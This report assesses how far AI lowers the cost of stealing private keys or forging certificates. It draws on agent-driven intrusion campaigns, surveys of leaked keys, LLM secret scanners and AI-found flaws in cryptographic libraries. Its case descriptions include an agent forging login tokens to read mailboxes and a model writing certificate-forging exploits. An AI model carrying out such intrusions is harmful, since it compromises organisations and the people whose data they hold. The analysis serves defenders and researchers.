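ARTEX is an open-source program that runs teams of AI agents to test a network's defences by trying to break in. A person sets a goal, and the agents divide it into steps, run the tools, read the results and decide what to try next. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that attackers adopted it within weeks of its release in July 2026. The code disappeared from GitHub on 8 October, but copies kept spreading. According to one count, 8,427 ARTEX control panels were exposed on the internet by 24 November, and 7,596 of them had first appeared after the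 removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a spying campaign by a Chinese state-backed group that the security company calls Vapor Panda. The group relied on ARTEX, which it combined with the Chinese model DeepSeek and a second, commercial model. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that the group began on 17 October and targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and 19 organisations in the United States. CrowdStrike confirmed later-stage activity at nine of them, where the attackers installed malware, tried passwords on other systems and explored the network.

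CrowdStrike also gave a much higher figure of about 70% of the targets, or roughly 140, which combines confirmed compromises with ones it inferred with moderate confidence (Kapko, 2026, *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*). The two figures measure different things. An attacker with a small foothold on a web server has in a sense compromised the organisation, but may still be far from obtaining any key.

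CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work, which are better evidence of what the AI did than a script's style is. In one intrusion, the human operator gave an agent authentication keys that the victim had not replaced since 2022. The agent used them to forge an administrator's login token and read people's mailboxes. In one mailbox it found settings for the organisation's VPN, the encrypted connection that staff use from outside. It combined these with a VPN key that apparently came from a 2024 email leak.

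Of these cases, this one comes closest to the theft of a signing key. It resembles Storm-0558 on a small scale, with an old key, a forged token and access to email. However, the operator already had the authentication keys when the agent started, so the AI only made them easier to use. CrowdStrike's account does not explain how the operator got them.

A second Chinese group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0940, used ARTEX against ConnectWise, a company whose software firms use to manage their customers' computers. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes how the group abused application credentials, which programs use to identify themselves to each other, to enter customers' Microsoft 365 systems. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, quotes Microsoft's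 figures of more than 2,250 customer accounts and 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that most of the targeting failed. In several successful cases, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the organisation.

On 5 December 2026 the FBI warned that attackers had been running campaigns of this kind since at least October. FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in the ordinary sense. An executive order requires the bureau to use that term, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). The FBI found scripts on the attackers' servers for testing credentials and guessing passwords. It also found data from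 Certificate Transparency logs. These logs expose false certificates, but attackers also use them to list a target's web addresses, which anyone can do without AI.

The FBI's warning names no victims and gives no number of incidents. According to The Hacker News, CISA has responded to "numerous" incidents involving AI tools but does not separate attempts from break-ins. CISA describes attackers using the same techniques against the same flaws as before, but faster and against more organisations at once.

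| Case | Reported by | Known targets | Secrets involved | Nearest approach to a CA, HSM or signing key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion with Claude Code, 2025 | Anthropic | At least 17 | Network logins | None reported |
| State-linked campaign, 2025 | Anthropic | About 30; a handful entered | Logins, authentication certificates | None reported |
| Nx, 2025 | Kurmi, Wiz | Possibly thousands of developers | Tokens, SSH keys, wallets | Token for releasing Nx |
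| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | CISA, Wiz | Over 500 packages in the first version | Tokens, cloud credentials | Tokens for releasing packages |
| Login exploit, 2026 | Google Threat Intelligence Group | None known | None known | None reported |
| Vapor Panda, 2026 | CrowdStrike | Over 200; later stages at nine | Administrator passwords, VPN key | Old keys used to forge a login token |
| Storm-0940, 2026 | Microsoft | Over 2,250 cloud customers | Application credentials | None reported |

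### What the reporters could and could not see

The published cases undercount attackers' use of AI, probably by a lot, and may not be typical of the unreported ones. Anthropic sees only what attackers do with Claude, so it may never know if one of them also uses another company's model or hires an expert. CrowdStrike and Microsoft mostly see their own customers' systems. An attacker who downloads an open model and runs it on their own computer leaves no record with any model company, and a careful attacker also removes the traces from the victim's network.

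Many of the organisations reporting these cases also have products to sell. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell protection against attacks, Anthropic sells AI, and Google and Microsoft sell both. The basic facts in Anthropic's reports are more believable because it is awkward for the company to admit that criminals misused its product. But Anthropic also uses the same reports to advertise how much Claude can do, and in the November report it urges security teams to use AI for defence. The FBI and CISA sell nothing, and their warnings confirm that attackers are using these tools, but they publish the fewest numbers.

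A bigger problem for estimating uplift is that these reports don't compare attacks with and without AI. Anthropic writes that one operator with AI can achieve the impact of a whole criminal team, and OODAloop quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, making the same point about the extortion case. Neither gives the team's size, its costs or the time it would have needed. Google reports that APT45, a North Korean group, sent a model thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and test exploits, work Google considers impractical without AI. This expert judgement may well be right, but nobody measured how much effort the work would have taken without AI.

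At least one source, OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026), compares the number of attacks before and after attackers used AI. It is an entry in an incident database, and its machine-written summary cites unnamed researchers for the increase. Even if attacks did double, the attackers may have hired more people or spent more money.

An attacker can use AI heavily without the AI being responsible for the result. Unit 42 studied a Chinese-speaking attacker who had DeepSeek look for targets, fetch exploits and start attacks without supervision, but the confirmed damage came from the attacker's manual work. A report that counted only the automated activity would have wrongly attributed the intrusion to the model.

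### Are speed and scale a fall in cost?

One reply is that no controlled comparison is necessary, because if the same few people can attack 200 organisations in the time they used to spend on a handful, each attack costs them less. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike makes roughly this argument in Kapko's article on Vapor Panda. In 15 years of tracking attackers who typed their own commands, CrowdStrike typically saw up to 40 commands an hour. With ARTEX, it has seen more than 1,500. Meyers adds that a mass campaign spread over 200 targets "costs them very little".

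The computing looks cheap. In one Vapor Panda intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, the word fragments by which model companies charge. CrowdStrike does not give the price, but at an assumed 10 cents to $3 per million tokens, reading those tokens would cost between $140 and $4,200. That is much less than the cost of weeks of an expert's time, but not clearly less than the cost of a few hours.

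But commands per hour are a poor measure of what an attacker gets for the money. An expert may type one command where an agent tries thirty, many of which fail. Typing by hand is also the wrong baseline for some of this work. Ordinary scripts have made thousands of password guesses a minute for many years, so Storm-0940's 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute are not evidence of uplift.

Scripts are much worse at interpreting an unexpected result and choosing the next step, so AI could replace skilled labour there. In an example Anthropic gives from the 2025 state-linked campaign, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. If an expert would have needed as long as Claude did, the human labour for that stage fell by at least 83% (ten minutes of review instead of one hour of work). Anthropic does not report how long an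 expert would have needed, and the figure leaves out the work of building the system around Claude.

Attacking more organisations can also lower the cost per success, even when most attacks fail. With ARTEX, Vapor Panda attacked about 200 organisations and got deep into at least nine, a success rate of about 4.5%. No one has published figures for what it could have done by hand, but suppose, to take invented numbers, that the same budget would have let it attack ten organisations and get deep into two. Its success rate would have been 20%, but each success would have cost more than four times as much. The result also depends heavily on what counts as a success, because CrowdStrike's estimate of 140 compromises is nearly sixteen times its count of nine.

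Scale and speed are therefore reasonable evidence that AI has lowered the average cost of breaking into *some* organisation, for attackers who will accept any weak target. They can expect to find passwords, access tokens, SSH keys and website keys, because almost every organisation has some of these. They are much less likely to come across a CA. An attacker who wants false certificates can try any CA that browsers trust, but there are far fewer such CAs than ordinary companies, and their issuing systems have protections that most companies lack. An intruder would still have to reach a machine with permission to request signatures. AI agents have done similar work in ordinary networks, moving from initial access to an administrator's account, but these reports contain no example from a CA.

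Speed also matters when a secret is about to expire. If a token's owner replaces it every day, an attacker who needs three hours can use a stolen copy, but one who needs a week cannot. This is presumably why the FBI recommends short-lived credentials and systems that automatically revoke stolen ones. But the keys that Vapor Panda's agent used to forge a login token had been valid since at least 2022, so an attacker working slowly by hand could have used them too.

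## Surveys of private keys already leaked

Attackers can sometimes get a private key without breaking in, because developers publish keys by accident. They upload a key file to GitHub with their code, or build it into a packaged program that they share on DockerHub, a public library of such packages. Ferry and colleagues, who work at Google and GitGuardian (which scans GitHub for leaked secrets), measured how many of these keys belong to real websites.

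### From a leaked key to a website

GitGuardian had collected 945,560 different private keys from the two sites since 2021. A key file usually doesn't name its owner, so the researchers identified the websites in three steps:

1. They computed the public key that belongs to each private key.
2. They hashed each public key to get a short fingerprint.
3. They searched for the same fingerprint in Google's historical copy of the CT logs.

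A match is practically certain to be right, because two different keys almost never share a fingerprint. The certificate then gives the domain name.

Of the keys, 42,690 (4.5%) matched a total of 139,767 certificates. One key can match many certificates because some owners keep the same key when they renew. One key appeared in 4,614 certificates over three years. CT logs have no record of the unmatched keys, which include SSH and VPN keys and keys that people made for tests or documentation.

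Most of the matching certificates had expired, but 2,622 of the keys still had at least one valid certificate on 12 September 2025, with 4,972 valid certificates in total. The researchers confirmed 921 of the keys by connecting to the websites and checked the rest offline. They found only 80 revoked certificates, three of which had a compromised key listed as the reason. About a fifth of the valid keys from GitHub had leaked at least two years before the certificate's expiry date.

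The September figure is a snapshot. By their dates alone, 23,985 certificates were valid when their key leaked or became valid later. That is more than 4,000 for each full year of leaks. The total is an upper limit for the keys in the collection because it ignores revocation.

Anyone who finds a leaked key gets it for free, but they still need a position on the network path to use it. An attacker who wants a particular victim's key, such as one bank's, probably won't find it among the leaked keys. One of the affected companies runs a CA, but the study doesn't report that any CA's own signing key leaked.

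An attacker could repeat the matching without Google's help. The researchers estimate that downloading all the historical logs would take about two months and 40 terabytes of storage, but an attacker needs only the certificates that are valid now. Newer logs are also much faster to read. The researchers reached 3 million entries a minute, and at that rate a log of 2 billion certificates would take about 11 hours. The work is copying and comparing, so a language model would not speed it up.

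### Telling the owners

Ferry and colleagues sent more than 4,300 emails to 1,706 recipients and identified about 600 organisations. Only 54 replied, which they report as a 9% response rate. Even among companies they had identified with near certainty, only 36% answered. They also filed nine reports through bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting security problems. Three programmes asked for proof that the leak mattered, and three closed the report without acting.

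After three weeks the team contacted the CAs, which require proof that the reporter has the private key. It submitted 2,193 certificates to nine CAs, which revoked most of them within 48 hours, according to GitGuardian. GitGuardian reports a final result of "97% remediation" for the campaign. This seems to count as remediated everything except the 84 keys whose certificates still showed as valid in January 2026, when the team looked up all 2,622 certificates in Firefox's record of revoked certificates.

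| Status in January 2026 | Keys | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 1,534 | 58% |
| Not covered by the record | 506 | 19% |
| Revoked | 484 | 18.5% |
| Still valid | 84 | 3% |
| CA not included in the record | 14 | 0.5% |

The 97% figure is too high. Some of the expired certificates may have been revoked first, which the lookup would not show because it reports expiry before anything else, but others expired without being revoked. When the researchers checked the 506 uncovered certificates online, 78 were still valid. This brings the number of usable keys to at least 162, so the true figure is at most 94%. Owners may also have obtained new certificates for the same leaked keys, which this lookup would miss. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) states that all the certificates were eventually revoked, but the study's own numbers contradict this.

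GitGuardian attributes 27 of the 84 remaining certificates to small CAs that did not revoke them, six to unresponsive government bodies and 51 to organisations that took no action.

### How many secrets leak, and how long they work

Private keys are a small share of leaked secrets. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025, of which about 430,000 (1.5%) were unencrypted private keys. GitGuardian also retests secrets that worked when it first found them.

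| Year of leak | New secrets on public GitHub | Still working when retested |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11 million | Not given |
| 2022 | 14 million | 64% |
| 2023 | 18 million | 66% |
| 2024 | 21 million | 70% |
| 2025 | 29 million | 77% |

Nearly two thirds of the 2022 secrets still worked when they were retested in January 2026, about four years after the leak. This result does not apply to website keys, because GitGuardian can test a password or token by checking it with the service it belongs to, but a private key has no such service. Certificates also expire even if the owner does nothing.

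The yearly totals depend heavily on what one counts. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) calls GitGuardian's number "a vendor measurement, not a census". GitGuardian first reported 23.8 million secrets for 2024, then lowered that to about 21 million after improving its filter for false alarms. GitHub counted more than 39 million for the same year.

GitGuardian sells tools for finding and managing secrets, and its annual report ends with an offer of a free trial, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The certificate study is less open to this bias, because Google took part and a key either matches a certificate or doesn't.

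### Code written with AI assistants

If developers who write code with AI leak more secrets, AI could make keys easier to steal even when attackers don't use it. GitGuardian found that in 2025, 3.2% of commits (batches of code changes) that named Claude Code as a co-author leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) repeats the finding that AI doubled the leak rate.

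But that figure is an average for the year. Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the rate for human-only commits, and fell to 13 by December, about the same as the human-only rate. GitGuardian notes that the fall coincided with the release of a new Claude model in late September, but it didn't test whether the model was the cause.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of AI. For much of the year, Claude Code's commits had about twice as many lines as others, so the difference in leaks per line was probably small. Developers chose whether to use it. More than half of GitHub's active developers in 2025 were new that year, and beginners may be both more careless with secrets and keener on AI. None of these surveys compared the same developers with and without an assistant, and GitGuardian gives no separate leak rate for private keys.

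Claude Code's commits accounted for only 0.9% of the secrets leaked that year, or roughly 260,000, while the total grew by about 7 million. Public commits rose by 43% and leaked secrets by 34%, so the average commit contained slightly fewer secrets than in 2024. AI may well have caused some of the growth in code, and with it some of the leaks, but GitGuardian doesn't estimate how much.

AI has created new things to leak. GitGuardian found 1.28 million leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports that developers also put passwords and tokens into the plain-language instructions they write for AI agents, where existing scanners do not look for them. Leaking these secrets can be expensive, but most are not the private keys behind certificates.

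### Language models against ordinary scanners

Private keys are among the easiest secrets to find, because the usual file format starts with a line that labels the contents as a private key. Ordinary scanners search for such patterns very cheaply. In *Scanning 5.6 million public GitLab repositories for secrets*, Marshall describes running TruffleHog, the scanner that the Shai-Hulud worm also used, on every public GitLab repository. The scan took about a day and found 17,430 working secrets. It cost about $770, or 4.4 cents per secret, so even a free language model could save an attacker only that much on each one.

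Having a language model read everything would cost far more. Marshall's $770 paid for TruffleHog to search each repository in full, including its earlier versions, at about 0.014 cents per repository. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, the same money would pay for a model to read about 1,400 tokens of each repository, or perhaps 140 lines of code.

Pattern matching is often inaccurate. In *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023), GitHub's scanner had the highest precision (75% of its alarms were real) but low recall (it found only 6% of the real secrets). Scanners that match more broadly raise many false alarms. On ten popular repositories, *Argus* (2025) counted 370 false alarms from TruffleHog and 635 from another scanner, Gitleaks.

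Language models are good at separating the real alarms from the false ones. Ahmed, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Leak Detection in Software Issue Reports using LLMs*, tested this on issue reports, in which programmers describe bugs. Pattern matching alone caught every known secret, but only 6.8% of its alarms were real. The researchers then had a small language model, trained for the task, judge each match from the surrounding text. Of the alarms it kept, 94.8% were real, but it missed about 6% of the real secrets. Each decision took 0.10 to 0.13 seconds, and the researchers ran their models on a single high-end consumer graphics card.

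The model did less well outside the benchmark. In 1,489 reports from other projects, it found 26 of 30 secrets but also raised 25 false alarms, for a precision of 51%. The researchers read 500 random reports by hand and found no secret that the patterns had missed. This is some evidence that the patterns miss little, but if secrets were as common in this sample as in the 1,489 reports, it would contain only about ten, too few to rule out that the patterns miss unusual kinds.

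*Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) applied the same two steps to source code. Given a few examples, GPT-4o reached 93% precision and 95% recall on a sample in which half the candidates were real secrets. When it sorted secrets by type, it did best on private keys, which pattern matching already finds easily. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* reports that a language-model check removed 76% of the alerts that customers had confirmed were false. The test included only false alarms, so it did not measure how many real secrets the check would discard.

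Reducing false alarms helps defenders more than attackers. A company's security staff may have to investigate every alarm. An attacker can instead have a script try each token, as TruffleHog does, or look up each private key in the CT logs, so a wrong match takes almost no effort to rule out.

Of these benchmarks, only *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) might show a model finding secrets that scanners miss. It compares nine scanners on 194 credentials in the code that one organisation's live web applications sent to visitors' browsers. The best scanner found 77.8% of them. Claude Opus 4.7 had helped compile the list of correct answers, so Gorijala treats it only as a reference, and the benchmark can't show whether it would beat the scanners in a fair test. Only manual analysis found 27 of the credentials, which Claude and all nine scanners missed. The types of credential tested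 were mainly passwords, tokens and cloud keys, with no category for the private keys of certificates.

### Working out what a secret opens

AI might help attackers find more secrets in chats and other messages, where a secret may have no recognisable format. GitGuardian found that about 28% of incidents came entirely from outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira. An attacker usually has to break in before reading such messages, as the Nx attackers did before their malware searched victims' computers with AI tools. The closest available evidence is the tests on public issue reports, where pattern matching seemed to miss few secrets.

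An attacker also needs to know what a secret opens, and ordinary software can often find that out too. For a website key, the attacker can look up the domain name in the CT logs. For database passwords, *AssetHarvester* (2024) describes a program that traces a password and a server address through the code to check whether the same database connection uses both. Marshall used a built-in TruffleHog function to find out which company's Slack a leaked token belonged to.

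Ferry and colleagues could not match roughly 900,000 of the private keys to a certificate. If one of these is an SSH key, a nearby script or note may name the server, and a language model could find it there. Vapor Panda's agent did something similar when it combined an old VPN key with settings from a mailbox. But no one has tested how many of the unmatched keys a model could link to a system, or what that would cost, and many may be test keys that give access to nothing.

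Researchers have also used language models to find out whom to warn about leaked keys. Marshall had Claude look up the security contacts for 2,804 domains, and Ferry and colleagues used AI agents to search the websites of affected domains. An attacker could use the same method to pick out the most valuable victims from a long list of leaked keys. Ferry and colleagues found the agents useful but still had no contact for about 1,300 certificates. Neither project recorded how long the search would have taken by hand.

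## Searches for flaws in cryptographic software

Most programs that need cryptography get it from a shared library, such as OpenSSL or wolfSSL, which handles keys, makes signatures and checks certificates. A mistake in the library can expose keys or let false certificates pass in every program that uses it, even if the keys are strong and have not leaked. Since 2025, AI systems have found dozens of mistakes in these libraries. Few of them would have given an attacker a private key or a working false certificate, and those few depended on particular versions or settings.

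### How a programming error undoes sound mathematics

A CA signs a hash of a certificate rather than the certificate itself. A program that checks the signature has to compute the hash, check that it is long enough, apply the method that fits the CA's key, and reject the certificate if anything fails. Skipping one step can cancel the protection of the others. For example, finding a different certificate that matches a given 256-bit hash takes about 2²⁵⁶ tries, which is infeasible, but if the program skips the length check and also accepts 8-bit hashes, finding a match takes about 256 tries.

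Brubaker, Jana and colleagues describe two errors of this kind in *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*. Apple's Mac OS and iOS did not check that the key a server signed with matched the public key in its certificate, so an impostor could show a bank's real certificate without having the bank's private key. GnuTLS, a free library, treated certain errors in reading a certificate as a successful check.

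Memory errors can expose the key itself. Most of these libraries are written in C, in which the programmer must track where each piece of data ends. If a program reads past the end, it may send out whatever is stored next to it. The best-known example is Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that became public in April 2014. OpenSSL let a computer test a connection by sending a short message and asking for it back. The request stated the message's length, which OpenSSL did not check. A request that overstated the length got back the message plus up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory.

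Heartbleed had been in OpenSSL for two years, and the internet survey company Netcraft estimated that about 17% of secure websites were exposed. At first, experts disagreed about whether the leaked memory would contain private keys. Cloudflare, which runs servers for other companies' websites, set up a vulnerable server and invited people to steal its key. Two people succeeded within hours, one with about 2.5 million requests and the other with about 100,000. They did not need to break RSA, and the requests cost them almost nothing.

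### Fuzzing and frankencerts

A Google engineer found Heartbleed while reviewing the code, and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently while improving its testing tools. Before language models, most automated searches used fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing finds many memory errors but few missing checks, because a library that accepts a false certificate does not crash. A random string is also very unlikely to resemble a certificate closely enough for the library to read it.

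Brubaker and colleagues avoided both problems in 2014. They collected 243,246 real certificates by scanning the internet, took them apart and recombined the parts at random, along with some artificial ones. This produced 8,127,600 "frankencerts", which libraries could read but which often broke the rules in unusual ways. The researchers then gave every frankencert to eight libraries and looked for disagreements, a method called differential testing. If one library accepts a certificate that the others reject, at least one of them is probably wrong.

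The test produced 208 discrepancies with 15 underlying causes, about one cause for every 540,000 frankencerts. MatrixSSL accepted certificates in an old format that did not show whether the owner was a CA, so anyone with such a certificate could have issued false ones for any domain. GnuTLS, PolarSSL and CyaSSL (since renamed wolfSSL) did not check what a key was meant for, so a thief with a company's code-signing key could also have impersonated its website.

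Differential testing misses any mistake that all the libraries share, and random recombination is unlikely to produce a forgery that an attacker would have to calculate. Still, this sets a high bar for AI, because twelve years ago an ordinary program found several ways to make widely used libraries accept false certificates.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it released only to about 50 organisations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic's own researchers searched with it:

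1. They put the program and its source code on an isolated system without internet access.
2. The model ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain a flaw.
3. Starting with the most promising files, separate copies of the model each examined one. The instruction amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." Each copy read the code, ran the program to test its guesses and wrote a report.
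4. Another copy read the reports and filtered out flaws that were false or unimportant.

The model found errors in several of the most popular cryptographic libraries. Some of these errors would have let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt traffic. All of them were mistakes in the code, not weaknesses in the algorithms.

One of the most serious flaws was in wolfSSL, which runs on billions of devices, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). When verifying certain elliptic-curve signatures, wolfSSL did not check that the hash was long enough or that the signature type matched the CA's key. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that forged certificates without the CA's private key. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl* records that the company reported the flaw on 26 March 2026. wolfSSL's developers released a patch on 8 April, and Anthropic published the details on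 2 June.

Botan, a library for C++ programs, had a simpler mistake. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026) traces it to a misleadingly named function, which checked whether a certificate had the same name as a trusted one but not whether the two were the same certificate. Version 3.11.0 added code that relied on this function to recognise trusted certificates, so a false certificate with a copied name could pass. Wiz notes that credit for the discovery went to Nicholas Carlini "with Claude".

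#### How many of the findings are real

By May 2026, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Six outside security firms did most of the checking. The reviewers confirmed 1,587 findings (90.6%) as real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. A later count by Anthropic (2026), dated 2 November, covers findings of all severities from several Claude models. Reviewers had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2%. Both counts cover all kinds of open-source software, so the rate for cryptographic libraries may differ.

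"Valid" is also a broad category that includes flaws somebody else had already reported and flaws the developers don't intend to fix. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the developers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the developers rated 51.3% that way.

In April, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected that Anthropic had not published the false-alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output. The review figures are only partial evidence of that rate, because the model had filtered its own reports first. As with leaked secrets, false alarms matter less to an attacker, who can test a forged certificate on their own copy of the library.

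### AISLE and others in OpenSSL

The security company AISLE has searched OpenSSL with its own AI system since August 2025. Fort, in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, counts three flaws in the September 2025 release, twelve in January 2026 and five in April. OpenSSL's developers rated one flaw High severity, three Moderate and 16 Low.

The flaw rated High, from January, was a memory error in reading encrypted messages that could have let an attacker run code on the victim's machine under certain conditions. Three of the January flaws had entered the code between 1998 and 2000. One of the September flaws might have exposed private keys, because on some ARM processors the time OpenSSL took to make signatures with SM2, a Chinese standard, depended slightly on the key, and an attacker could have measured that time precisely. Many of the others could only crash a program.

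AISLE takes credit for all twelve January flaws, though OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits one of them jointly to a researcher from another organisation.

On 9 June 2026 OpenSSL (2026) announced fixes for 18 more flaws. The only one rated High was a memory error in checking signed messages, which Thai Duong of the company Calif found with Claude. But three flaws rated Low had more to do with private keys and certificates:

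- A missing check in an uncommon type of key exchange let a malicious partner work out the victim's private key after a small number of exchanges. The attack needs a victim who keeps using the same key, mainly in CAs' certificate management systems and in custom software.
- A typo disabled a check on new root certificates that a CA sends to its clients. An attacker could have substituted a root of their own, but only with credentials from the office that checks applicants for the CA.
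- An error in decrypting messages could have let an attacker sign or decrypt with a victim's RSA key without ever seeing it. OpenSSL's developers knew of no program that was exposed to this.

The announcement credits all three to Alex Gaynor of Anthropic without mentioning AI. Gaynor also worked on the Mythos Preview report, so he may well have used the model.

The ratings show that a flaw with an alarming description can be of little use to an attacker, so the number of flaws found is a poor guide to the cost of stealing a key. Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]*, lists nine further flaws, two of which the security firm Trail of Bits found in collaboration with OpenAI. None of the nine would reveal a private key or make a program accept a false certificate. Most can only crash a program or exhaust its memory.

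### What a search costs

Carlini and colleagues give total costs for two Mythos Preview searches, neither of which was of cryptographic software. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000. They found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash the machine remotely, and produced several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library for processing video, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws. Both totals include the runs that found nothing.

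The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The flaw cost the whole $20,000 if it was the only useful result, or around $500 if it was one of about 40 equally useful findings. The totals also seem to cover only the use of the model, not the researchers' time or the checking.

We can only roughly estimate the cost of finding a flaw in a cryptographic library. Mythos Preview's findings in wolfSSL led to eight CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of security flaws. If that search cost as much as the one on OpenBSD, it cost at most $2,500 per entry. AISLE reports how many flaws it found in OpenSSL, but not what it spent or how many false alarms its system raised.

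An attacker pays to find a flaw once but can use it against many targets until they update, so the cost of the search is spread across every successful compromise. A $20,000 search would add $20,000 to the cost of compromising a single target, but only $200 per target if the attacker compromised a hundred. Cheaper searches therefore save the most per compromise for an attacker who wants one particular victim. An attacker with thousands of victims already spent little per victim on the search, although a lower price may let in attackers who could not afford one before.

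### AI against other methods on the same code

wolfSSL provides the closest thing to a direct comparison. Before Anthropic's search, the company had tested its roughly two million lines of code with fuzzing and static analysis (examining code without running it). Its own staff, outside experts and auditors had also reviewed the code. The company also spends thousands of dollars a month on testing with Claude Opus and other models. None of this had found the flaws behind the eight CVEs.

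This is good evidence that Mythos Preview added something to the best tools the company had, including older AI models. It doesn't measure how much, because Anthropic and wolfSSL did not give each method the same time or money. The order also favoured Mythos Preview, which came last. Fuzzing and human review had already removed the flaws they were good at finding, and nobody tested how many of those Mythos Preview would have missed.

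OpenSSL's records show that different searchers often find the same flaws. AISLE reported one of the April flaws on 6 January, and Gaynor reported it on 10 March, 63 days later. Other researchers, including a team at the Chinese company Tencent, independently found two more of AISLE's five. For two flaws in the June release, Gaynor's reports came 36 and 45 days after someone else's. OpenSSL doesn't record which tools most of these people used. But if several groups can find the same flaw within a few months, an attacker probably can too.

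The attacker may not need the most capable model either. An essay on Schneier on Security reports that AISLE reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use. But AISLE gave those models the relevant code, and choosing where to look is a large part of the work.

### From a flaw to a compromise

An attacker can use a flaw only if the victim runs an affected version with the right settings. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026) lists wolfSSL versions from 3.12.0 up to, but not including, 5.9.1 as affected. GCVE (2026), a public database of flaws, adds that the program must also have a newer signature method, either EdDSA or ML-DSA, switched on. Botan's mistake affected only version 3.11.0.

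| Flaw | What an attacker could gain | Main condition | From report to patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolfSSL, certificate check | False certificates for any website | EdDSA or ML-DSA switched on | 13 days |
| Botan, certificate check | False certificates that pass as trusted | Version 3.11.0 | Not given |
| OpenSSL, signed messages | A crash, possibly control of the program | Program uses the older PKCS#7 functions | 43 days |
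| OpenSSL, key exchange | The victim's private key | Long-lived key of an uncommon type | 54 days |

An attacker would also have needed a position on the network path to a victim whose app or device used wolfSSL to check certificates. Such apps and devices seldom require Certificate Transparency (CT). Chrome, Safari and Firefox don't check certificates with wolfSSL, so the flaw would not have made a fake bank website, the example Anthropic gives, look legitimate in those browsers.

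Memory errors take more work to exploit, because the attacker has to turn a crash into something useful despite the protections in modern systems. Models became good at this later than at finding flaws. Given flaws in Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Expert testers told Anthropic they estimated that some of the exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. But even Mythos Preview failed to exploit any of the remotely reachable memory errors it found in the Linux kernel, after several thousand scans.

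Attackers can mostly skip this step when they exploit errors in certificate checks. Once an attacker knows how to forge a certificate that a library accepts, the forgery works every time, with no memory protections to defeat. Finding this type of flaw is a much larger part of the total work, so AI that reduces the work of searching brings the attacker closer to a compromise.

Timing limits how an attacker can use either type of flaw. Before the patch comes out, the attacker can use the flaw only if they have also found it. Afterwards, anyone can compare the old and new versions to find what was fixed, and many devices get the update late or never. AI also helps attackers exploit known flaws. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those.

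#### Has anyone used these flaws?

Within days, attackers used Heartbleed to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency and to hijack login sessions on a company's VPN. The security database stack.watch still lists its exploit probability as 100% (*OpenSSL OpenSSL Popular Crypto Implementation Library*). It is harder to know how many website keys attackers stole, because their requests left no trace in ordinary server logs.

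The available checks found no attacks using the flaws found with AI, but most of the checks were early. On 21 April 2026, less than two weeks after the patch, CISA recorded no exploitation of the wolfSSL flaw in an assessment included in GCVE's entry. Wiz found no evidence of attacks on Botan when the flaw became public. Action1's *CVE-2026-45447* reports no verified exploitation of the High-rated OpenSSL flaw from June. An attack with a forged certificate on a few devices could easily go unnoticed, so these checks are better evidence against mass exploitation than against a small, targeted attack.

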